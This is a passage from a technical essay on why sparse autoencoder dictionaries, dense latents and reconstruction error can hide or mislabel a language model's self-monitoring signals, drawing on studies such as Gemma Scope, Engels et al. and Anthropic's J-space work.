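Suppose a chatbot registers its own mistake in one reply out of 100. If each reply is 1,000 tokens long and the signal lasts for one token, it occurs once in 100,000 tokens of the chatbot's output. That should be common enough for even the smallest of the three dictionaries to have a latent for it. But if chatbot output makes up only a thousandth of the SAE's training text, the signal occurs once in 100 million tokens of that text. By Templeton and colleagues' rule, a dictionary with a latent for the signal would then need about eight times as many live latents as their largest one had. Their training text contained no conversations in the format that Claude uses.

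This estimate is very rough, because the rule comes from things with names, such as cadmium and turnips. Representing a strong signal would reduce the reconstruction error more than representing a weak one of the same frequency, so a strong signal might get a latent sooner. The mechanism might also respond to other people's mistakes, which are common on the web. If so, it could easily have a latent, but one labeled something like "corrections" or "factual errors".

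A disturbed internal state is an even harder case. In the experiments, Lindsey disturbed the model's activations by adding a vector to them, and no ordinary text produces exactly that effect. A mechanism that responded only to such disturbances would never be active on the SAE's training data, so even a larger dictionary would not capture it. But a model would have little reason to learn a mechanism like this unless it was also useful on ordinary text. It seems more likely that any mechanism that responds to disturbances also has an everyday function, and that its latent, if it has one, is labeled for that function.

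### How the training text changes the dictionary

SAEs trained on different text can learn quite different dictionaries for the same model. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024) compares two SAEs for a small chat version of Alibaba's Qwen1.5. Both have 32,768 latents and were trained on 400 million tokens. One was trained on the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots.

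The researchers tested how well each SAE's latents could rebuild a known direction in the model that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and affects whether the model refuses. A single latent from the chat SAE did as well as about 32 from the web-text SAE. This difference was hard to see in the usual measures, since the web-text SAE still explained 75% of the variance on conversations, compared with 81% for the chat SAE.

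The SAE's training text even mattered more than the model version. An SAE trained on the base model's activations from conversations captured the direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations from web text. The researchers had put both kinds of text in the chat format, so format alone doesn't explain the difference. They tested only one small model, with one SAE per combination of model and text. Still, the result fits Templeton and colleagues' rule, since requests of this kind are much rarer on the web than in chat logs.

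For self-monitoring, it probably also matters who wrote the text. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) of Google DeepMind explain that the Gemma Scope SAEs for chat models were trained on ordinary text presented as if a user had written it, not on the models' own replies. Further training on conversations that included replies made the SAEs better at detecting harmful intent, but closed only about half the gap with a simple probe. The replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M come from many different chatbots, and a model may represent the mistakes in another chatbot's reply differently from its own. An investigator looking for a latent for noticing one's own errors should therefore use plenty of text that the model itself wrote, including replies in which it made mistakes.

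#### Dictionaries for one subject

Some researchers train an SAE on text about a single subject so that fewer latents represent anything else. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 on about 195,000 medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained about 15 to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs of similar size. They also had latents for infectious mononucleosis and for taste sensations, while many of the Gemma Scope latents active on similar text were for words such as "often", "get" and "used".

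In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) started from a general SAE instead. For physics, they used a sample of 9,200 tokens to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of related web text, then continued training the SAE on that text. The resulting SAE covered many more of the rare physics terms than one given the same extra training on general web text.

They also tried a different loss for rare concepts. An ordinary loss averages the errors $\mathcal{L}_j$ on the $N$ examples in a batch, so a few badly reconstructed examples have little influence. Muhamed and colleagues used a tilted loss:

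$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{1}{t}\,\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\,t\,\mathcal{L}_j}\right)$$

When $t$ is close to zero, this is close to the ordinary average, and when $t$ is very large, it is close to the largest loss. Suppose nine examples each have a loss of 1 and the tenth has a loss of 5. The tenth example has 10% of the weight in an ordinary average, but about 86% of the influence on training when $t = 1$. Muhamed and colleagues found that training this way improved the detection of rare concepts but somewhat reduced precise control over individual ones.

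Both approaches require someone to choose the subject. Physics text is easy to collect, but text on which a model registers its own confusion is much harder to find because nobody knows in advance which text that is. Transcripts in which a model corrects itself are an obvious place to start. However, an SAE trained on them would also learn many latents for the language of correction, such as "wait" and "actually", and researchers would have to separate these from any latent for the underlying state.

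The text that researchers use to *label* latents can mislead them in the same way. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a unit that was more active on the username "bombayrocks", and on a question about what "bomb" means in slang, than on a request for bomb-making instructions. Its example passages had made it look specific to bomb-making. Similarly, someone who labeled latents using only conversations about AI feelings could conclude that a latent for feelings in general was specific to AI feelings.

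### Dense latents

Researchers usually call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. *Jumping Ahead* reports that such latents tend to be harder to interpret, but that they made up less than 0.06% (fewer than 80) of the roughly 131,000 latents in one SAE. Because dense latents are active so often, even a small number can make up a large part of the reconstruction. If 80 latents were each active on 20% of tokens, an average of 16 of them would be active on each token.

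Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that dense latents often reflect something real in the model, though many researchers had for some time regarded them as a failure of training. Much of the paper's evidence comes from Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

#### Antipodal pairs

Sun and colleagues first noticed that dense latents tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. They measured this by comparing each latent $i$ with every other latent $j$:

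$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(w_i, w_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

If two latents have opposite encoder rows and opposite decoder directions, both cosines are close to −1, so their product is close to 1. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9 on this measure. The same trend appeared in GPT-2 and in TopK SAEs.

A likely explanation is that a latent's activation can't be negative. Suppose the model has a single scale that runs from negative to positive. The SAE needs one latent for each end, and an automatic labeller will probably give them unrelated labels.

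Gao and colleagues had seen pairs of opposite latents in GPT-2 and interpreted them differently. The less dense latent in each pair always seemed uninterpretable, so they conjectured that it merely canceled out mistaken activity in the other, as a result of imperfect training.

#### Removing the dense directions

To test whether training creates dense latents by itself, Sun and colleagues took an SAE for the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, deleted the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. When they instead deleted a subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE again learned dense latents. They got the same result for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

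This is good evidence that dense latents come from directions in the activations and not just from training noise. It doesn't show that the model uses those directions, or that each dense latent corresponds to one of the model's own units. An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that the dense subspace stays much the same across random seeds while the individual latents vary. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same pattern for unstable latents in general.

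#### What dense latents track

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents they could explain into six types.

| Type | What the latents track |
|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence |
| Context-binding | Which of the main ideas in the particular text is current |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token, some of which regulate confidence |
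| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token |
| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb |
| Principal-component | The direction along which activations vary most |

Latents for position in a sentence or paragraph are mostly in the early layers, context-binding latents are in the middle layers, and alphabet latents are dense only in the last layer. Together, the six types cover less than half of the dense latents. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of several sparse features.

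Anthropic found something similar in a transcoder with 30 million units that can each write to several layers. Its researchers could interpret 6 of the 10 densest units, mostly in terms of grammar and how the text divides into tokens. They were surprised that any interpretable dense units remained at that size, since one might expect feature splitting to break them up. They found no antipodal pairs, probably because a transcoder's units describe steps of computation, which needn't have opposites.

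### Dense latents that regulate confidence

The nullspace latents are the most relevant to self-monitoring, because some of them affect how confident the model's predictions are. A standard measure of confidence is the entropy of the predicted probabilities $p_t$ for the next token:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

Entropy is zero if the model puts all its probability on one token, and high if it spreads the probability over many.

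After the last layer, the model rescales its activation vector to a standard length and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score for each token. Some directions, the matrix's approximate nullspace, have almost no effect on the scores. Adding a large vector in one of these directions doesn't directly favor any token, but it makes the activation vector longer. The rescaling then shrinks the vector's other components, which also shrinks the differences between the scores.

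Suppose the part of the vector that affects the scores has length 3, and the model adds a perpendicular nullspace component of length 4. The total length is now 5, so after rescaling, the part that affects the scores is three fifths as large as it would have been. Two tokens whose scores would have been 5 apart are now 3 apart. The same token is still the favorite, but if those two are the only choices, its probability falls from 99.3% to 95.3%.

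Sun and colleagues found that 75% of the last-layer latents with a sizable nullspace component were dense. They removed the directions of such latents one at a time and measured the effect on entropy. Removing one latent's direction had a much larger effect than removing the others, and it made the predictions more confident. The effect was much smaller when they held the rescaling factor fixed, as we would expect if the latent works mainly by changing the length of the vector. The combined activity of this latent and its opposite also correlated strongly with entropy.

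This is close to the definition of a self-monitoring mechanism, since the signal concerns the model's own prediction, applies across subjects and affects the output. But the correlation with entropy doesn't show that the latent measures uncertainty, because the latent also causes it. A radiator's setting correlates with room temperature even if the radiator has no thermometer. Something earlier in the network presumably determines how strongly the latent activates, and that would be a better candidate for a monitor, but these experiments didn't test for it.

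The latent is also in the last layer. No later layer can use its activity, which can therefore affect the rest of the conversation only through the token the model outputs. If a model writes that it is unsure of an answer, the latent's activity at earlier tokens can't have directly influenced that statement. A confidence signal in an earlier layer could contribute to both the statement and the latent's activity.

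An automated search would probably miss a possible confidence signal in nullspace latents. Sun and colleagues found these latents hard to interpret from the text that activates them, and the tokens they promote are mostly meaningless fragments that the model rarely saw in training. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy, so finding a nullspace latent isn't enough to identify a confidence signal.

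### Signals that are present all the time

SAEs rest on the assumption that each feature is absent most of the time. That assumption is reasonable for a feature representing the Golden Gate Bridge, but not for information such as "I am the assistant", which a chatbot may need at every token of its replies.

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a constant signal without a latent. The decoder adds a bias, $b_{\text{dec}}$, to every reconstruction, and the sparsity penalty doesn't apply to it. If the assistant direction $p$ were equally strong on every token in the training text, the bias could include $p$. The dictionary would then contain no assistant latent, even if the model relied on that direction constantly.

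Now suppose that $p$ is present on 90% of tokens, with a strength of 1, and absent on the rest. An SAE could use a latent that points along $p$ and is active on that 90%, at an average penalty of $0.9\lambda$. Or it could put $p$ in the bias and use a latent that points along $-p$, active only on the other 10%:

$$\hat{x} = p + f(x)\,(-p), \qquad f(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the assistant is speaking} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

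This gives the same reconstruction at a penalty of only $0.1\lambda$, so training favors it. The latent would probably be labeled something like "human speaker", and the model's information about being the assistant would appear in the dictionary only as that latent being inactive. Real signals vary in strength, so the outcome would be less clear-cut, but a search for latents that are active when the assistant speaks could still easily fail.

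Researchers' filters can have the same effect. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet about itself, they excluded latents that were also active when someone asked about the weather. This is a sensible way to remove latents for the chat format, but it would also remove any signal about the model's own state that is present in every conversation. That may be one reason the remaining latents were so often about ghosts and robots.

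#### Averaging over a whole turn

In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) looked for properties that are spread over many tokens by averaging the activations over each turn in a conversation and training an SAE on the averages. Averaging mostly cancels out the details of individual words but keeps properties such as topic and tone.

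In one example, a chatbot says that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95, when the correct answer is 88. An ordinary SAE for the model Qwen2.5 7B had active latents for digits and numerical reasoning, but none for the error. The turn-averaged SAE had an active latent labeled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles" and another for confidently stating incorrect mathematical facts.

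These examples don't show that the model noticed the mistake, because Der and colleagues chose them by hand to illustrate the contrast, and Claude wrote the labels after reading only the most strongly activating turns. If chatbots usually get this kind of puzzle wrong, a latent that responds to the puzzle itself would be active mainly on wrong answers, and Claude could reasonably label it as a latent for wrong answers. The SAE was also trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M, so the model was mostly processing other chatbots' mistakes. A fairer test would compare the latent's activation on correct and incorrect answers to the same puzzle.

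Turn averages seem to give a fuller description. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a Claude model that compared the two types of SAE preferred the turn-averaged latents as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. They were worse for picking out a particular turn from a set of ten, at 74% against 95%. They also lose information about timing, so they could not show whether a model detected a conflict before it began to write about one. Averaging doesn't solve the problem with the bias either, because a signal that is the same in every turn is still constant after averaging.

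### Dense latents that look like self-awareness

Position in the text is a more ordinary explanation than continuous self-awareness for a latent that stays active throughout a conversation about consciousness. Gao and colleagues found that the two densest latents in their GPT-2 SAEs were always the same pair, one more active later in the text and the other more active earlier. In a long conversation about a chatbot's inner life, the first would become steadily more active, which could look like growing self-awareness. It would rise just as much in a conversation of the same length about plumbing, so researchers should routinely make this comparison.

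Their SAEs also always had a latent for the first position in a text, and its activity there was high and nearly the same every time. This makes it more plausible that a strange reading on the first token of a session, like the one Labenz described for Claude Mythos Preview, comes from the token's position.

Context-binding latents could be more misleading, because their apparent meaning changes from one text to another. Sun and colleagues describe a pair of latents that, in one text, seemed to track facts about a casino and the search for a buyer. In a different text, the same two latents seemed to track healthcare and a press conference. Steering with such latents also moved the model's output toward the ideas they had tracked in that text. For the pairs with the strongest effects, a language model judging the outputs rated 2 to 5% of cases unclear when given examples from the same text,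 but 53 to 80% when given examples from other texts.

In a conversation about whether an AI has experiences, a latent like this could seem to represent the AI's experiences, and steering could seem to confirm it, even though the latent has no particular connection to the self. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that these latents have a fixed but very abstract meaning, but a label based on one conversation would be wrong either way.

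Principal-component latents lie along the direction in which activations vary most, so changing them could alter many kinds of output, including what the model says about itself. A large effect on claims of consciousness would therefore be weak evidence of self-monitoring unless other kinds of answers stayed the same.

### Whether to discard dense latents

Smith and colleagues give a practical argument for discarding dense latents. Label scores usually average over all latents equally, so a dictionary can score well even if the latents that contribute most to reconstruction are uninterpretable. In an extreme case, nearly all the latents could respond to specific pairs of words while a few dense ones reconstructed the entire activation. Weighting each label's score by how often its latent is active reveals this problem, and many dictionaries score worse by that measure because of their dense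 latents.

They also explain why standard training allows dense latents. A penalty on the number of active latents depends only on the total activity. Two latents that are each active on 20% of tokens cost the same as one at 39% and one at 1%. Smith and colleagues therefore added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency $p_i$, so that the penalty is proportional to

$$\sum_i \left( p_i + \frac{p_i^2}{p_0} \right)$$

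where $p_0$ sets the frequency at which the extra term becomes important. In an SAE with about 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, this removed most dense latents and made the reconstruction only slightly worse. The frequency-weighted label scores generally improved.

Smith and colleagues are unsure whether this is progress. The dense latents might be meaningful in ways nobody yet understands, and the penalty might just split each one into several less frequent latents that are equally hard to interpret. A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* similarly objected that dense latents might jointly represent a common feature with several dimensions. If so, splitting them could raise the label scores while moving the dictionary further from what the model represents.

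The arithmetic supports this worry. With $p_0 = 0.1$, a latent that is active on half of all tokens adds 3.0 to the penalty. Five latents that each cover a different fifth of those tokens add only 1.0 in total, even though the number of active latents per token is the same. If the original latent represented "I am the assistant", the replacements might be "assistant gives medical advice", "assistant writes code" and so on. Their labels would probably score better than the original's, and an investigator would find five self-related latents even though the model had one signal.

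Discarding a few dozen uninterpretable latents may be a reasonable tradeoff for most purposes, but it is a poor one in a search for self-monitoring, because a confidence signal could be active on most tokens and hard to label from text. Sun and colleagues' results suggest treating the dense latents as a group and testing what their shared subspace does before interpreting any one of them.

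## Reconstruction error: the part of the activation no latent explains

An SAE's latents never reconstruct an activation perfectly, and the reconstruction error, $e(x) = x - \hat{x}$, has no label. In Templeton and colleagues' SAEs, this error may have accounted for as much as 35% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations. Searching the latents' labels would miss a self-monitoring signal that was mostly in the error.

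### What the error consists of

Gao and colleagues found that the error shrinks as dictionaries grow but levels off above zero. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the remaining error in public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B.

They tested whether a linear function of the activation could predict the error. If a dictionary simply lacks latents for some directions, the error is roughly the part of $x$ that lies along those directions, and a single matrix can compute it. Other errors are harder to predict this way. For example, an encoder might wrongly leave a latent inactive because its input was just below a threshold. Engels and colleagues found the matrix $B$ that best predicted the error and used it to split the error in two:

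$$e(x) = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{\big(e(x) - Bx\big)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

Depending on the SAE, the matrix explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. Some of this could have been shrinkage, since the Gemma Scope reconstructions were about 10% too short. But shrinkage alone would make the predicted error point in the same direction as the activation, and the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5.

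When Engels and colleagues compared dictionaries of increasing size at the same L0, only the linear error shrank in the middle layers. They extrapolated these trends to dictionaries larger than any they had tested, which gave them three components of the error.

| Part of the error | Linearly predictable? | Expected change as the dictionary grows |
|---|---|---|
| Absent features | Yes | Shrinks toward zero |
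| Remaining linear error | Yes | Persists |
| Nonlinear error | No | Stays about the same |

The absent features are those that a large enough dictionary would learn, such as features for the London boroughs that had no latent in the largest Sonnet dictionary. The other two parts are less well understood, and the boundary between the first two depends on the extrapolation. Nonlinear error fell when the SAEs used more active latents per token, and it also seemed to fall in some other layers as dictionaries grew.

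Engels and colleagues tested whether linear and nonlinear error differ by training a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the SAE trained on linear error, and its labels scored about five percentage points lower. This suggests that nonlinear error contains fewer ordinary features, but the differences are small.

Engels and colleagues also tried to reduce the error without retraining the dictionary. They replaced the ordinary encoder, which chooses its latents in one step, with gradient pursuit, a slower method that adds latents one at a time. At each step, it adds the latent that best matches the unexplained part of the activation and readjusts the latents' strengths. With the same number of active latents, this reduced the unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. Gradient pursuit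 might recover a self-monitoring signal if the SAE had a good latent for it that the encoder sometimes failed to activate, but not if the dictionary had no suitable direction.

### What the error costs the model

Replacing a model's activations with their reconstructions makes its predictions worse. Gao and colleagues estimated that inserting their 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4 made it predict text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

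Jin and colleagues reported prediction scores of about 0.96, which make the damage from reconstruction look smaller because they measure it relative to the damage from deleting the activations entirely. Suppose that deleting the activations raises a model's average loss by 8, where the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. A score of 0.96, close to the perfect score of 1, then means that the reconstruction raises the loss by 0.32. This multiplies the probability of the correct token by $e^{-0.32} \approx 0.73$ on a typical token.

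Engels and colleagues also added each part of the error back separately, and each restored the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. The nonlinear error therefore affects the model's predictions, even though it is harder to interpret.

### Error nodes in circuit studies

Researchers who trace a circuit try to work out which latents caused which others on a particular prompt. Since the latents don't add up to the activation, they include the error as an extra term:

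$$x = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i + e(x)$$

If they hold $e(x)$ at the value it had on that prompt, the sum is exact and the model gives its original output. In a circuit diagram, this term appears as an error node, usually one for each layer and token.

An error node can contribute to later computation just as a latent can. Suppose we want to know what made a later latent for refusal active, and let $g$ be the gradient of its activity with respect to $x$. To a first approximation, the contributions are the terms on the right:

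$$g \cdot x = g \cdot b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,(g \cdot d_i) + g \cdot e(x)$$

If the error term accounts for 40% of the total, then 40% of the explanation is an unlabeled node. Diagrams often have no arrows leading into error nodes, so the chain of causes stops there. Engels and colleagues found that SAE outputs from the immediately preceding parts of the network could predict at most about 10% of the total error. They warn that large error terms make circuits harder to interpret.

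Holding the error fixed can also hide part of a mechanism. Changing an early latent would normally change the error in later layers too. If the experiment keeps that error at its old value, any effect that passes through it disappears, so a self-monitoring circuit that partly relies on this route would look weaker than it is.

The contribution $g \cdot e$ depends on the direction of the error as well as its length. Suppose a reconstruction has length 10 and is perpendicular to $g$, while the error has length 1 and points in the same direction as $g$. The reconstruction then accounts for about 99% of the squared length of the activation, but the entire contribution to the refusal latent comes from the error.

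### When one direction dominates explained variance

Explained variance can be misleading even as a measure of reconstruction. In many language models, a few entries of the residual stream take enormous values at certain tokens, often the first one in the text. These massive activations attract the attention heads of later layers, and they can put most of the variation along a single direction, the first principal component. (Some of the dense latents described earlier also follow this direction.)

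Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show how this inflates the usual score. Let $w$ be the share of variance along the dominant direction. If the SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the total variance is approximately

$$U_{\text{total}} \approx (1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

where $U_{\text{rest}}$ is the unexplained share of everything else. For Qwen2.5 7B, the dominant direction held about 99.9% of the variance. Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of the total but missed 33% of the rest, which is where we would expect to find most information about the content of the text.

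The problem varies greatly between public dictionaries. In Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction was typically about 2.1 times the share for the whole activation. The ratio was only 1.02 to 1.05 in the original Gemma Scope, the Llama Scope SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2. The OpenAI SAEs avoid the problem by rescaling each activation first, and their ratio would be 10.9 in the model's original units.

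Massive activations can also distort experiments that remove latents. In GPT-2, removing a single latent could raise the model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) by 17%. But 47 of the 50 latents with the largest effects had no match in a separately trained SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents.

Delisle and Tan explain that the SAE builds the dominant direction out of dozens of latents that each point only partly along it. The parts that point in other directions cancel out, but they no longer fully cancel when one latent is removed. In four models, removing only a latent's contribution outside the dominant direction caused 88 to 100% of the damage on average, which supports this explanation.

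This is compatible with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that latents which recur across seeds matter more to the model's predictions, because importance and reproducibility were weakly but positively related across Delisle and Tan's full dictionaries. The exceptions were at the very top of the ranking, which is where people look. Someone who removed latents one by one to see which ones a model needs to describe its own state could easily pick one of these artifacts.

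As a remedy, Delisle and Tan subtract the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, 73 to 99.5% of the 50 most important latents then had a match in another run, and the SAEs did up to 44% less damage to the model's predictions. Missing a third of the variance outside the dominant direction was unusually bad, but even their best standard SAE missed about 12% of it.

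### A small component that controls what the model reports

A more basic difficulty is that variance doesn't measure function. The clearest evidence comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026), which looked for the information that a model can put into words, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

#### The Jacobian lens

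For every token in the model's vocabulary, their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to say that token, either immediately or later. It measures how a small change to the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ in layer $\ell$ at position $t$ affects the final layer at that position and later ones, and averages the result over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

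Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that converts the final layer into token scores gives one direction for each token. Averaging helps the lens pick out directions that promote a word such as "soccer" across many contexts, rather than directions that happen to promote it in only one prompt.

A sum of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights can approximate any activation. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of all such sums the J-space. The best approximation is the activation's J-space component, and the remainder lies outside the J-space.

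#### Swapping concepts

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They had already obtained a vector for each concept by asking Claude to talk about it and subtracting the average activation for other concepts. They split each vector into its J-space component, which held a median of only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance, and the remainder. Then they used one part or the other to swap Claude's chosen item for a different one.

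A second experiment used questions with an unspoken intermediate step. For example, to answer "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?", a model must first identify the spider. Gurnee and colleagues replaced this intermediate concept with another and checked whether the final answer changed to match.

| Experiment | J-space share of the vector's variance | Success with the J-space part | Success with the rest |
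|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a chosen item | 6–7% | 59% | 5% |
| Answering a two-step question | about 10–15% | 61% | 28% |

Success meant that the new item was among the five most likely answers in the first experiment, and that the matching answer was the most likely one in the second.

In the first comparison, Gurnee and colleagues rescaled both parts to the same length, so the result shows that the J-space directions influence the report much more for a given amount of change. It doesn't directly show that the 6 to 7% has more effect at its natural size than the other 93%, but a further test makes that more plausible. When they prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers, swapping the rest of the vector had no effect on the named item, and in the two-step questions the success rate fell from 28% to 6%. So the larger part of the vector seems to influence answers mostly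 through the smaller one.

These percentages describe vectors for individual concepts. For complete activations, the J-space component explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions would explain.

#### Signs of self-monitoring in the J-space

One experiment comes close to the self-monitoring we are looking for. Gurnee and colleagues told the model to copy a sentence without thinking about a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The model copied the sentence perfectly, but the concept usually appeared in the J-space. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93% of trials, and "damn" in 82%. In the base model, before Anthropic trained it as an assistant, the figures were 17% and 30%. None of these words appeared when the model was told to think about the concept.

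The copied sentence was the same in every condition, so the model could not have inferred its failure from its own output. But the instruction could have made the words appear, much as people often think of something when they try not to. The concept appeared in nearly every trial, so there were few successes for comparison. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the failure caused the words to appear.

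When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-space directions in some of the middle layers, Claude described its stream of consciousness in a much more detached and mechanical way. Other disturbances of the same size had little effect. However, removing the J-space directions had a similar effect when Claude described another person's experience of waiting for bad news. The J-space therefore seems to support rich descriptions of experience in general, and the effect on Claude's self-description is not evidence of a separate mechanism for observing itself.

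The model also uses information outside the J-space. When it continues text with fixed-width lines, it tracks the character count to determine where to break each line. No number appeared in the J-space unless the task required the model to report the count or reason with it. A monitor of the network's own state could work in the same automatic way. It would still count as self-monitoring if later computation used its output, even if the model couldn't report it.

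#### What outside researchers made of the results

Anthropic invited several researchers to comment, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory. The theory holds that information becomes conscious when it is available to many processes in the brain at once. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they and their colleagues are broadly impressed and see preliminary signs of self-monitoring in the results. They recommend testing whether the J-space represents confidence, errors and the limits of what the model knows.

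In the same collection, the AI consciousness researchers Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that this kind of research has produced, though they remain very uncertain whether the models have subjective experience. They point out two weaknesses in the method. The lens selects directions for their effect on the model's output, so we should expect those directions to be unusually influential even if they have little else in common. Each direction also corresponds to a single token, so the J-space may leave out parts of the model's real workspace, such as concepts that take several tokens to name. Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge this second limitation.

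### How much could be in the error

Suppose an SAE explains 85% of the variance in a layer's activations, leaving 15% in the error. The J-space component accounts for at most 10% of the variance, so the arithmetic allows the SAE to miss all of it. An SAE that explained 95% would have to capture at least half of a J-space component that held 10%, but it could miss all of one that held 5%.

A single signal could be much smaller. Gurnee and colleagues found that about 25 J-space directions are typically active at once. If together they account for 10% of the variance, each accounts for about 0.4% on average, and losing one completely would reduce explained variance from 85% to 84.6%. If the signal were present on only one token in a thousand, the average would fall by 0.0004 percentage points, which is too little to notice.

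Even the 99.96% explained variance that Delisle and Tan reported for Qwen wouldn't rule this out. Only about 0.11% of the variance in that model lies outside the dominant direction. A component that held a tenth of that 0.11% would account for 0.011% of the total variance, which is less than the roughly 0.04% the SAE left unexplained.

These calculations show only that explained variance can't rule out a missing self-monitoring signal. They aren't evidence that the error contains one. If an SAE missed the same proportion of everything, an error of 15% would contain only 15% of the J-space component, and most signals would remain in the reconstruction, but weaker.

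#### SAE latents inside the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues' analysis of SAE latents suggests that dictionaries capture a good deal of the J-space. They used the lens to calculate how strongly each latent's decoder direction promotes every token. A latent counted as aligned with the J-space if its direction strongly promoted a few tokens and had little effect on the others. They excluded latents that were active mainly just before the model produced the promoted word, since these are closer to output commands than to concepts the model is considering.

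By this measure, at most about 15% of the latents in a layer were aligned with the J-space. One of the aligned latents was active on text about numerical limits and ranges, and it promoted the word "limit" in several languages even when the model wasn't about to say it. The latents outside the J-space were mostly for syntax and bookkeeping, such as the loop variable in a piece of code or the first digit of a page range in a citation.

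The MLPs of later layers also amplified the aligned latents much more than the others. In some of the middle layers, they amplified the most strongly aligned latents even more than the lens's directions. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these latents may match the model's real workspace better than the lens does, because a latent isn't restricted to a single token. So we can't assume that the J-space is mostly in the reconstruction error.

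This doesn't show which parts of the J-space are missing. A direct test would apply the lens to the reconstruction and the error separately. If "damn" ranked highly for the original activation and the error but not for the reconstruction, the dictionary would have lost that signal. Researchers could then restore only that part of the error and see whether the model's behavior changed.

An investigator who searches only the aligned latents could also miss a monitor that works automatically, like the character count. Such a monitor could easily have a latent outside the J-space with a label about punctuation or formatting.

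### Why a large error is not evidence of a hidden self

Every SAE leaves some error, including SAEs for GPT-2, on recipes and legal contracts as well as conversations about consciousness. It would therefore be just as wrong to treat the unexplained part of an activation as the location of a model's inner life. Engels and colleagues' results suggest more ordinary sources, such as features the dictionary hasn't learned and others it represents badly. After analyzing the errors of their own SAEs, O'Neill and colleagues similarly hypothesized that much of the error comes from linear features the SAE hasn't learned.

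Reconstruction error that grows when a chatbot talks about itself would be a little more interesting, but the SAE's training text could explain it. As described earlier, an SAE trained on web text reconstructed a small Qwen model's conversations less accurately than one trained on conversations. Both SAEs were applied to the same model, so the extra error came from the training text rather than from what the model was representing. Many SAEs were trained on few conversations in which an AI discusses its own nature, so we should expect them to reconstruct such conversations badly.

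Engels and colleagues also found that the size of the error is largely predictable. A linear probe on the activation could predict 70 to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length, and larger SAEs mostly had large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. Researchers would therefore need to match the conversations for format, length and vocabulary before attributing any difference in error to their subject.

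If replacing a model's activations with their reconstructions makes it stop reporting its own states, then the error matters to the reports, but it might matter to almost everything else the model does as well. The experiment therefore needs a carefully chosen control. As Engels and colleagues recount, Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that SAE errors damaged a model's predictions more than random changes of the same size. The difference disappeared when other researchers used changes in the direction between two real activations, which are presumably more like the changes that occur naturally. Gurnee's result was therefore not enough to show that the errors contained something especially important.

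Finding a signal in the error with a probe doesn't show that the latents missed it. Much of the error is a linear function of the activation, so it can carry some of the same information as the reconstruction. If a probe detects low confidence equally well from both, the latents still capture the signal, though it may be divided among many of them. If the probe worked only on the error, that would show that the latents are missing something. Researchers would still need to show that the signal concerns the model's own state and that the model uses it.

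## Dictionaries that describe the text more than the computation

Reconstruction error is the part of the activation that a dictionary leaves out. The dictionary's latents can also mislead, because they may describe the text a model received more than what the model did with it.

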